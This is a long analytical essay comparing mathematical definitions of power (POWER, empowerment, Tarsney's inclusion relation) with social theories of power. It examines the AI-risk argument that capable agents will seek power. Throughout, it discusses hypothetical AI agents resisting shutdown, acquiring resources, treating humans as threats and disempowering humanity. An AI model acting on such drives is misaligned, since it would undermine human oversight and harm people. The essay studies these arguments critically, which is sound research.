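# Power as retained options, as recognised rights and as collective action: comparing formal and social-theoretic definitions

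## What the formal and the social accounts of power are used for

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), "power" usually means an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, where an agent is any system that chooses actions for their consequences. Some researchers have defined a mathematical measure of this ability. Sociologists and political theorists mostly use the word for a relation between people, such as one person's ability to make another comply. Both uses matter to a well-known argument about AI risk. The argument is that power helps with most goals, so a capable AI agent will seek it almost whatever its goals are, and people may lose their own power if the agent succeeds.

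The first step of the argument is about an agent's means. Money and staying switched on both help with many aims, and one can check either claim without asking what happens to anyone else. The last step is about what people can still do, decide or refuse once the agent has got what it wanted. So "power" has to mean the same thing throughout, or the argument needs a premise that connects the two senses. Otherwise it is no better than arguing that Anna is more powerful because she can lift twice what she lifted last year, so somebody else must now be weaker.

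### How the argument came to be about power

The early versions barely use the word "power". *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes "drives", meaning tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. They include drives to improve itself, to keep its goals from changing, to protect itself and to acquire resources. Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, he explained that a robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it will act to stop anyone from turning it off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces each drive to a conditional. For example, if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources make for better chess, then the agent should get more resources. This conditional doesn't require a second party. The lecture does mention people who might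 unplug the robot and people it steals from, and Omohundro's point about them is that an agent of this kind does not by default care whom it hurts.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. The thesis is that a few instrumental goals would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources.

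Bostrom's closing example is an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. A footnote adds that human beings may be threats and certainly are physical resources. Bostrom also limited the thesis, noting that an agent that arrives late among competitors may find nothing left to acquire. He thought the possible presence of other powerful agents complicated the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understood.

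Power plays little explicit role in either paper, as Tarsney remarks in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), and later researchers brought it to the front. The move is natural enough, since survival, resources and better cognition all add to what an agent can achieve, and one word covers them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made it the centre of an argument with six premises, all about the years up to 2070:

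1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would lead to.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
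4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole scenario at about 5 percent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. By power he means, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. He writes that power is useful "almost by definition" and suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name for seeking it.

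That is power as a means, whereas premise 5 is about people losing power. The abstract words premise 4 as the systems seeking "power over humans", while the full statement does not specify over whom they seek power. Carlsmith commits no fallacy here, because he makes people's loss of power a separate premise with its own probability. But someone who knows only the short form of the argument can easily miss the step from systems seeking power to people losing it.

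The part about agents and their means also contains more than one claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. He argues that the second is much harder to establish because agents have several goals at once. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The conclusion about humanity requires a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower everyone.

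Carlsmith also answers a related objection, that most humans don't seem especially power-hungry. He argues that difficulty often holds them back, since few people try to found a billion-dollar company but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is consistent with the robbery example, because picking up the cheque harms nobody. The argument about AI needs agents that would go ahead even when, as in the robbery, doing so harms someone. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim. He grants that one can imagine a system that has a bad goal but never considers plans that involve seeking power, such as a grid controller that is meant to supply two towns and plans to supply only one.

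### Goals and rewards in a Markov decision process

Proving anything about "most goals" requires exact definitions of the terms. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) bases its definitions on the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice over time. For example, the model could describe a delivery robot in a small building. Its states are the places where it can be (dock, corridor, kitchen, storeroom) plus "off". In each state it has some actions, such as moving next door, staying put or switching itself off, and for each action the model gives the probabilities of the states that may come next. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. From "off", every action leads back to "off".

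A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. If the kitchen gets 1 and every other state gets 0, the robot's goal is to be in the kitchen. Moving the 1 to the storeroom changes the goal but leaves the building the same.

Later rewards count for less. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that lies t steps in the future shrinks by the factor γᵗ. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step and so on, a course of action is worth

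r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

An optimal policy is a rule for acting that makes this sum as large as possible, or its average when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the robot leaves the dock, reaches the kitchen in two steps and stays there. With the kitchen goal and γ = 0.9, the sum is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. With γ = 0.5, it is 0.5. If the robot switches itself off instead, the sum is 0.

Changing the discount rate can also reverse a choice. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the next step is worth 0.9 and a reward of 2 four steps away is worth about 1.31, so the robot waits. At γ = 0.5, the rewards are worth 0.5 and 0.125, so it takes the nearer one. At γ = 0, as Turner and colleagues observe, an optimal policy accounts only for the next state. Such an agent gains nothing by keeping options open, where an option is any future course or outcome it can still bring about from its current state.

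Of the five goals that each reward a single state of the building, a robot that is off can achieve only the goal of being off, while a robot at the dock can still achieve any of the five. Turner and colleagues build on this kind of comparison. They note that philosophers have defined power in many ways, and they adopt one definition, the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

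A Markov decision process has only one chooser. Other people can appear in it only as part of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A guard who lets the robot into the storeroom because it carries a pass can therefore be represented by the same transition as a door that opens for anything that moves. Something similar is true of Turner and colleagues' everyday example, "money is power", since money helps with many goals only as long as other people keep accepting it.

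### Power among people

Social theorists distinguish the guard from the door because the guard can refuse. Max Weber, the German sociologist, defined power as the chance that someone within a social relationship can carry out his own will even against resistance, whatever that chance rests on. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Both definitions require at least two people, so a castaway alone on an island with tools, food and a boat may be able to achieve many goals but has no power in either sense.

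These are definitions of power-over. Steven Lukes sets out this and two other common terms, power-with and power-to, in a new preface to his book *Power: A Radical View*, published by Circus Bazaar. Power-over is the ability to bring others under one's control. Power-with is what people have when they combine to achieve something. Power-to is the ability to bring about significant outcomes, and it is the closest of the three to the formal definitions.

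A basketball team has power-to, power-over and power-with. A player who practises until she can shoot with either hand gains power-to. The coach, who sets the training and decides who plays where, has power over the players. When five players complete a passing move that none could make alone, they exercise power-with. The coach example comes from the philosopher Amy Allen, and Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses it to show that power over people doesn't always disempower them. An honourable coach acts with the team's consent and for the players' good. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power-over.

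Lukes writes mainly about power-over. He holds that we attribute social power to individual or collective agents, and never to machines or algorithms. If he is right, an AI system would have to count as an agent before anyone could ask how much social power it had.

Bales uses the three phrases to identify the flaw in the quick version of the AI argument, which assumes that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. That is true of domination, where someone is always dominated, but not of power-to. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and become able to do more, and the patients who recover can do more too. The instrumental convergence thesis is about power-to, so the step from "AI systems will gain power" to "people will lose it" is invalid as it stands.

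Bales does not conclude that people are safe. An AI system might seek power over humans because their labour is useful or because they could interfere. It might also use up things that people need without trying to control anyone. The basketball team illustrates this second possibility. The player who learns the new shot takes nothing from her teammates until the coach has to choose five starters and benches someone who used to play. Whether a gain in power-to leaves anyone else worse off depends on what is scarce, not only on the size of the gain.

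### Checking an argument that starts from options

An argument from a formal result about options to a claim about society can go wrong in several ways. A reader can check for them in this order.

1. How does the argument measure options? An average over goals depends on which goals go into it. Turner and colleagues show that if the only goal under consideration is to reach the state of shutdown, then shutdown itself gets the highest POWER.

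2. Which options count? Somebody has to draw up the list of states before any measuring starts. The delivery robot's storeroom could be one state, or one for every shelf it might stop at.

3. What is true by definition? If "power" just means whatever helps with most goals, then the sentence "power helps with most goals" predicts nothing. The sentence "control of computing hardware helps with most goals" does make a prediction, and it could turn out false.

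4. What do rights and joint action add? John Searle traces much of power to rights and duties that people collectively recognise, and Hannah Arendt holds that power exists only while people act together. A model with one chooser may record the effects of either and still leave out what produces them.

5. Does the conclusion about people follow? "Disempowerment" can mean that people come under illegitimate control, that they lose the means to build a decent life, or that humanity no longer has a say in where civilisation goes. Bales treats these as separate outcomes with separate conditions. In one of his scenarios people keep most of the Earth's resources and go on running a flourishing society there, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide what happens in it.

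## Measuring power by the options an agent keeps

Researchers have proposed several mathematical ways to compare how much an agent can do from different positions. Turner and colleagues average how well the agent could do over many goals. A measure called empowerment counts, roughly, how many different results the agent's actions could produce. Tarsney uses no number, and instead checks whether everything possible from one position is also possible from another. You can work out all three by hand on small examples, and they don't always agree.

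### POWER: an average over goals

To compute POWER one needs a Markov decision process, a state s in it, a discount rate γ and a probability distribution over reward functions. The distribution settles how much weight each goal gets. The formula is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the agent's current state, s. V\*(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that an optimal policy for R would collect from s, so it measures how well the agent could achieve that one goal. E is the average over all the reward functions, weighted by the distribution.

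The average of V\*(s) alone is already a rough measure of power. Turner and colleagues start from it and find two faults. The first is that V\*(s) includes R(s), the reward for the current state, and the agent can't control where it already is. Suppose most goals in the distribution put a high reward on the kitchen, and the delivery robot is in the kitchen with a flat battery, so it will be off at the next step whatever it does. The average of V\*(s) is high only because of the kitchen reward, which the robot can't affect. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards that come later.

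The second fault is that the sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose a robot is already off and every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The average reward is then 1/2 per step, and V\*(s) averages 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. The total grows because more future steps count, even though being off is no better a position than before. Once R(s) is removed, the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³, ..., which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards in which the nearest weigh most, and it stays between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. For the robot that is off, the formula gives (0.1/0.9) · (5 − 0.5) = 0.5 at γ = 0.9, and the result is the same at every other discount rate.

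Now suppose the robot stands at a junction with k doors. Each door leads in one step to a room that the robot can never leave, and each room has its own reward, independent of the others and uniform between 0 and 1. An optimal policy takes the door to the room with the highest reward, M, and collects M at every later step:

V\*(s) − R(s) = γM + γ²M + γ³M + … = γM/(1 − γ)

The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns this into M, so POWER is the average value of M. The highest reward is below some number x only if all k rewards are, which has probability xᵏ. It exceeds x with probability 1 − xᵏ, and the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the area under that curve:

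E[M] = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

One permanent outcome gives 1/2, two give 2/3 and three give 3/4. The gains shrink quickly, and going from nine outcomes to ten adds only 1/110.

The discount rate cancels here because the robot chooses straight away. If it must first pass through a corridor where it has no choice, POWER is (1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1). With three rooms at the end, POWER is 0.625 at γ = 0.5 and 0.725 at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

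An agent's POWER also depends on whether it can stay in the state it prefers. Turner and colleagues compute the POWER of a state in which the agent can either remain or visit a neighbouring state from which it must return on the next step. With uniform rewards, this is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1. In that limit, access to the neighbouring state every other step raises POWER by 1/12, half as much as if the agent could also stay there, which would raise its POWER from 1/2 to 2/3.

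Another of their results shows that a patient agent can lose a lot of POWER in one move only if it can't quickly undo that move. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that can each reach the other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the delivery robot therefore loses at most 0.01 by moving from the dock to the corridor, because it can go back. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of every room in the building approaches 5/6, since the robot can settle in any of the five states, while the POWER of "off" is 1/2.

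All these fractions depend on the uniform distribution. Suppose instead that most outcomes are worthless to the agent, so each room has a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The best of k rooms then averages 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.1 for one room, 0.19 for two and 0.271 for three. More rooms still give more POWER, but three rooms now give about 2.7 times as much as one, compared with 1.5 times under uniform rewards. So a claim that some step "doubles an agent's POWER" is hard to interpret without knowing the reward distribution.

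POWER also assumes that the agent plays optimally, which can give odd results. Some policy has a person buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that she has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. Their example is a fork in an environment with a very large number of actions. Going left leads to a choice between two outcomes, each reached by half of the actions. Going right leads to three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, as a safe opens to only one combination. For an agent that knows everything, going right is better, at 3/4 against 2/3 with uniform rewards. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions knows how to reach only one outcome on the right, so going right scores 1/2 and going left is better.

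POWER gives every state a number, so one can compare any two states. A high number doesn't by itself predict that agents will head for that state. The measure suits problems with rewards and a discount rate, provided someone is willing to say how much weight each goal deserves.

### Empowerment: how much the agent's actions can change

Empowerment is a measure of an agent's options that requires no goals. It goes back to *Empowerment*, a 2005 conference paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), by the same researchers, describes it as essentially quantifying the options that are available and visible to an organism. A 2013 survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani, also titled *Empowerment*, motivates the measure with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

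Empowerment borrows the concept of channel capacity from information theory, where it means the largest amount of information that a sender can reliably get through a communication channel. Empowerment treats the agent's actions as the signals sent and the later state, as the agent's sensors register it, as the message received. To calculate it, one needs to know how probable each later sensor reading is after each action or sequence of n actions. One also has to choose the number of steps n, called the horizon, but doesn't need rewards or a discount rate.

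With A for the actions and S for the later reading, the definition is

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the result, which is its uncertainty in bits before we know what the agent did. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the agent's action. The difference measures how much the result depends on the agent's choice. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all the ways the agent could pick its actions, because it measures what the agent could do, not what it will do.

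In a deterministic world each action has one certain result, so H(S | A) is 0 and only H(S) remains. H(S) is largest when all m reachable results are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ m. Empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. At the junction with one, two and three doors, it is 0, 1 and about 1.58 bits respectively. A robot that is off has an empowerment of 0 bits but a POWER of 1/2, because POWER is an average over goals and some goals reward being off.

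When actions can fail, counting the reachable outcomes is no longer enough to calculate empowerment. Suppose the junction has two doors, and each leads to the intended room with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1. Empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53. POWER falls much less, from 0.667 to 0.633, because the robot still gets the better room nine times out of ten and the worse room is worth something. For more complicated cases, Salge and colleagues describe how to calculate empowerment with the standard Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts with every action equally likely, raises the probability of the actions whose results differ most from the average result, and repeats this until the estimate stops changing.

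The first demonstration used a maze of 10 by 10 cells, in which an agent could move in four directions or stay put. With a horizon of five steps, the agent has 3,125 possible action sequences, but many end in the same cell. Empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to about 11 reachable cells in the worst positions and 46 in the best. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a small closed room can have as much empowerment as one in an open field, because it doesn't get far enough to hit the walls. With a horizon of a hundred steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so all positions have the same empowerment.

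The appendix by Turner and colleagues contains a stronger case against looking only at the end point. In a small version of it, a robot can enter a left or right middle room, and then a left or right end room that it can't leave. In the first building, each middle room leads only to the end room on its own side. In the second, each middle room leads to both end rooms. In both buildings the robot can be in either of two rooms after one step and either of two after two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. But the second building allows more. If there are rewards in the left middle room and the right end room, the robot can get both in the second building but only one in the first.

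With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is about 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second. The gap closes as γ approaches 1, since which middle room the robot went through hardly matters if it is patient enough. Turner and colleagues also show a state whose empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows.

They grant that one could repair empowerment, perhaps by measuring the capacity from actions to whole trajectories (the sequences of states the agent passes through) instead of to end points. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a trajectory-based version. In the example, this version gives 1 bit for the first building, which allows two routes, and 2 bits for the second, which allows four.

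But their paper also shows that empowerment can be far higher when a person can't achieve anything she might want, and this problem remains whether one counts end points or trajectories. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps, and a robot decides which controls work. Under one robot policy, seven switches work but the way to all four goals is blocked. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives eight possibilities per step, 8³ = 512 trajectories and 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the switches are dead but the person can reach any goal. There are then only 13 trajectories (four goals at three possible times, plus never moving), or about 3.7 bits.

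I hesitate to count this as a success for POWER, because it gives the right answer only when somebody has restricted the goals to the four that the person might care about. If the distribution instead put independent uniform rewards on every state, including every setting of the switches, a patient agent at the board could hold any of 128 settings and would have a POWER of 128/129, compared with 5/6 in the helpful situation.

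Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in randomly generated situations, with no trap built in. They ranked 50 situations by empowerment and by a score that rises with a person's chance of reaching each of her possible goals, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The measures should agree more easily here than in general, because every possible result was also one of the goals.

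So empowerment is most useful when nobody can say what the agent might want, or when the only data are about which actions lead to which sensor readings. The measure does not use a list of goals even when one is available.

### Tarsney's inclusion relation: comparing sets of prospects

POWER needs a distribution over goals, and Tarsney's definition avoids one. He describes the agent's situation as a finite decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or something happens by chance, until each path ends in a final outcome. A strategy fixes what the agent would do at every choice. Together with the chances in the tree it produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. The set of lotteries available at a position t is ℒ(t), and one position confers more power than another if its set strictly contains the other's:

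tᵢ confers more power than tⱼ if and only if ℒ(tⱼ) ⊂ ℒ(tᵢ)

To compare two positions, one lists the lottery that each strategy produces, adds every mixture the agent could get by randomising, and checks whether one position's set contains the other's. A robot at a junction with doors to the kitchen and the storeroom can choose either room for certain or any mixture of the two. If a builder adds a door to the dock, the robot can still get all of those lotteries and some new ones, so its position confers more power. Knowledge can also enlarge the set. If an agent has to guess how a covered fair coin fell, every strategy gives a 50 percent chance of being right. If the agent may look first, it can choose any chance from 0 to 100 percent.

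Many pairs of positions have no ranking. For example, a junction with doors to the kitchen and the storeroom can't be ranked against one with doors to the kitchen and the dock, because each offers something that the other doesn't. More surprisingly, a robot stuck in the kitchen can't be ranked against a robot that can choose between the storeroom, the dock and the corridor. The second robot has higher POWER (3/4 against 1/2) and higher empowerment (1.58 bits against 0), but neither robot's set of lotteries contains the other's. The two positions are unranked because an agent that wants only to be in the kitchen would rather be stuck there.

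Tarsney also defines a more permissive relation that ignores which outcome is which. It asks whether the larger set would contain the smaller one after some relabelling of the outcomes. This ranks the free robot above the stuck one. It still doesn't rank everything, and Tarsney gives a pair of positions that shows why. With three outcomes, the pair works like this:

- In the first position the agent strikes out one outcome, and chance picks between the other two with equal probability.
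- In the second position the agent favours one outcome, which then has a probability of 3/5, while the others have 1/5 each.

An agent in the first position can't give any outcome more than a 1/2 chance, so it can't match the 3/5 available in the second. An agent in the second position can't bring any outcome's chance below 1/5, so it can't match the 0 available in the first. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't help because each position's options are already symmetric across all three.

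Which position is better depends on the agent's preferences. If two of the outcomes are worth 1 to it and the third is worth 0, striking out the bad one guarantees a value of 1, while favouring a good one gives an expected value of 4/5. If one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, favouring the good one gives an expected value of 3/5, while striking out one of the others gives 1/2. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent easy to please and the second hard to please.

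The numerical measures rank the pair anyway. In the table below, all outcomes are permanent, and POWER is calculated for independent uniform rewards and an immediate choice.

| Position | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 0.500 | 0 |
| Favour one of three outcomes | 0.600 | 0.21 |
| Strike out one of three outcomes | 0.625 | 0.58 |
| Two outcomes, each door 90 percent reliable | 0.633 | 0.53 |
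| Two outcomes, reliable doors | 0.667 | 1 |
| Three outcomes, reliable doors | 0.750 | 1.58 |

Striking out scores higher than favouring on both measures, but for POWER this depends on how the values of outcomes are distributed. If each outcome is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, most agents value few outcomes, if any, and favouring has more POWER, at about 0.168 compared with 0.150. The table also shows that the two unreliable doors have more POWER than striking out but less empowerment, so the measures can disagree even without differences in horizons or trajectories.

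Assigning a number to every position therefore requires choosing which goals or differences matter. The inclusion relation gives only the comparisons that can be made without that choice. It is the safest of the three definitions when one knows nothing about an agent's goals. But most real decisions open some possibilities and close others, and as Tarsney admits, the relation will then rarely apply. He considers only final outcomes, so an argument that depends on what happens along the way would have to treat each whole history as a separate outcome.

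### Other people as part of the environment

All of these definitions evaluate the position of one agent. Salge and colleagues see it as a strength that empowerment applies in the same way to money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. A social theorist would find this grouping remarkable, because a chimpanzee's status consists largely of how the other chimpanzees treat it. The calculation ignores this difference because it uses only the probabilities with which actions lead to results.

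If others do act, one has to settle their behaviour before calculating. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write this step out for a person and a robot. For each state they take the probability of each thing the robot might do, multiply it by the probability of what would happen next given both parties' actions, and add up the products:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a is the person's action, b is the robot's action, π is the robot's policy, and s′ is the next state. The summation removes the robot from the model, leaving only the link between the person's actions and the next state. Any Markov decision process with a single chooser relies on the same step. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) acknowledges that the standard formula for empowerment doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents, and Turner and colleagues write that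 they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

Tarsney illustrates the point with a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them proposed something else, the rest would go along. Tarsney's definition takes the others' actual dispositions as given, so each friend has absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

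Suppose there are three possible pizzas, so that each friend has a POWER of 3/4 and an empowerment of 1.58 bits. Dana then decides to insist on anchovies from now on. The others can now get only one pizza, so their POWER falls to 1/2 and their empowerment to 0 bits, although they have as much money and skill as before. Dana's scores stay the same because they depend on what she could propose, not on what she has decided to do. In Dahl's sense, the friends used to have power over one another, but now Dana has power over the others and they have none over her.

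## Deciding which options count

Before applying any of these measures, someone has to decide which outcomes count as different and how much weight to give each possible goal. Empowerment requires both decisions, since treating every distinguishable outcome as equally important amounts to a view about goals. Tarsney's inclusion relation avoids the second decision but still requires a list of distinct outcomes. These decisions can affect the result more than what the agent can do.

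### The same two doors, described twice

Suppose the delivery robot faces two one-way doors, the left to the kitchen and the right to the storeroom. If the rooms' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, half of all goals favour each door. The robot's POWER is 1/2 in either room.

The storeroom has k shelves, and the robot can park for good at any of them. A more detailed model of the same building treats each shelf as a separate outcome with its own independent reward. POWER behind the right-hand door is then k/(k + 1), by the earlier calculation for k permanent rooms. The share of goals that favour the right-hand door is also k/(k + 1), because each of the k + 1 rewards is equally likely to be the highest and k of them are in the storeroom. With two shelves both numbers are 2/3, and with ten they are 10/11.

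A robot with a random goal now goes right ten times out of eleven, only because each shelf was counted as a separate outcome. If the kitchen were also divided into ten parking places, half the goals would favour each door again. In general, with j outcomes on the left and k on the right, the share of goals that favours the right is k/(j + k).

The effect disappears if every goal values the shelves alike. There is then only one random reward on the right, however many shelves share it, and both results go back to 1/2. There are also cases in between. If a goal treats the shelves alike with probability q, and otherwise gives them independent rewards, POWER and the share of goals are both

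q/2 + (1 − q) · k/(k + 1)

For ten shelves, this is 0.70 at q = 0.5 and 0.54 at q = 0.9. So dividing an outcome into parts raises POWER only to the extent that the parts differ in value under the goals considered.

For empowerment, the robot's sensors determine which outcomes count as different. If they register only which room the robot is in, its empowerment behind the right-hand door is 0 bits. If they register the shelf, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A better camera would therefore raise the robot's empowerment even if the robot could reach no new places.

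### Counting the options on a menu

Economists ran into the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, compared opportunity sets, which are sets of options from which a person can pick one. They proposed three axioms for ranking such sets by the freedom they offer:

1. Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
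2. Strict monotonicity: a set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other.

Together, these three reasonable-sounding axioms imply that we must rank sets by the number of options and nothing else. For example, {bus, train} must rank equally with {car, bicycle}. By the first axiom, the bus alone offers as much freedom as the car alone, and adding the train to both gives {bus, train} the same rank as {car, train}. The first axiom also makes the train alone equal to the bicycle alone, and adding the car to both gives {car, train} the same rank as {car, bicycle}. Replacing one option at a time in this way works for any two sets of the same size.

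The second axiom is used to rank sets of different sizes. It ranks {bus, train} above {bus}, so by independence {bus, train, car} ranks above {bus, car}, and therefore above every other set of two. The same step shows that four options rank above three, and so on.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle" and did not recommend it, despite their theorem. They attributed the problem to the independence axiom, which takes no account of how similar the options are. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, recall Pattanaik and Xu's example of someone who can already use a blue car and is offered a red one as well. Under the axioms, a blue car alone is as good as a train alone, so a blue car and a red car must be as good as a train and a red car. But two cars that differ only in colour hardly give a person as much choice as a car and a train.

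Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, also criticised the first axiom. She argued that being limited to an option with good nutrition and basic liberties offers more freedom than being limited to one with starvation and severe restrictions. Without this axiom, each option can have its own positive weight, and a set's score is the sum of the weights. A good option with a weight of 5 then scores higher than three miserable ones together, if each of those has a weight of 1. She also proved that two sets are ranked the same way under all such weightings exactly when one set contains the other. This is the same pattern as in Tarsney's inclusion relation, with menus instead of lotteries.

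To account for diversity, Klemisch-Ahlert represents options as points in a space. A new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the convex hull of the existing ones, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For a thermostat with settings of 18 and 24 degrees, a setting of 21 adds nothing, whereas 27 does. Part of her justification is that a person who chooses repeatedly can get 21 on average by alternating between the two settings, but this doesn't help someone who wants 21 degrees on a particular night. The method also needs numerical coordinates for every option, and she concedes that goods such as self-respect are hard to measure.

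The economist Amartya Sen proposed describing a person's options as the combinations of "functionings" she can achieve, such as being well nourished or taking part in social life. As Klemisch-Ahlert reports his view, we should judge freedom by these combinations because goods and income are only means. A second car then adds little, because it supports much the same activities as the first, and a car adds nothing for a person who can't drive and has nobody to drive her.

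In his 1979 paper on preference for flexibility, David Kreps modelled a person who is uncertain about her own future tastes. She picks a menu now and an item from it later, when she knows what she wants. To value a menu, she works out how much its best item would be worth to her under each taste she might have, then takes the average. Say she is equally likely to want to drive tomorrow or to read on the way, and getting what she wants is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0. The train and the red car together are worth 1 to her. The two cars together are worth only 1/2, because the second car adds nothing unless she might care about its colour.

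POWER has essentially the same form as Kreps's measure, with goals in the place of future tastes. Plain counting also has this form if a person is equally likely to have any of n options as her favourite. A menu of m options then contains her favourite with probability m/n, so the longer menu is always better. Basteck and Lojkine extend this to rules under which several people's choices together determine the outcome. If all rankings are equally likely, the expected number of outcomes within a person's reach is proportional to her chance of getting her favourite. A simple count therefore weights goals too, by treating every outcome as equally likely to be the one the agent wants.

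### The Dreamland problem

Turner and colleagues' argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown depends on counting shutdown as a single state. They prove, roughly, that if one region of a model contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in another, separate region, then entering the larger region "tends to be optimal". They compare the regions by considering each goal together with the goals produced by swapping its rewards between states.

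Thorstad constructs a case in which this theorem implies that an agent will tend to choose something very close to shutdown, if it acts optimally. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, and the agent can move from any of these states to any other in one step. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal.

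The delivery robot originally has five options: four rooms and "off". If the rewards are independent and the robot is very patient, it goes wherever the reward is highest, so "off" is best for one goal in five. Replacing "off" with a Dreamland of 100 states gives the robot 104 states to choose from, and the best one is in Dreamland for about 96 percent of goals.

Thorstad thinks that Turner and colleagues have two possible answers, and he sees a problem with each. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then designers could easily remedy the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland and letting them enter it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but he argues that it gives up the counting argument. If an agent treats a huge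 network much like a single shutdown state, we can't infer much about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

The first answer helps less than it seems to, because the 96 percent figure rests on the assumption that agents value each sheep-counting process independently of the others. Building Dreamland does not give any agent such goals.

The best reply develops the second answer. Outcomes should count as different where plausible goals distinguish them. Few plausible goals distinguish one way of counting sheep from another, but many distinguish a kitchen where the coffee has arrived from one where it hasn't. On this view the similarity of the Dreamland states is a reason to merge them, and there is no matching reason to merge everything outside. Here is how the share of goals that favour Dreamland changes for the patient robot:

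| How goals value the states | Goals favouring Dreamland |
|---|---|
| All 104 states independently | 96% |
| Dreamland states alike, the four rooms independently | 20% |
| Dreamland states alike, and the four rooms alike | 50% |

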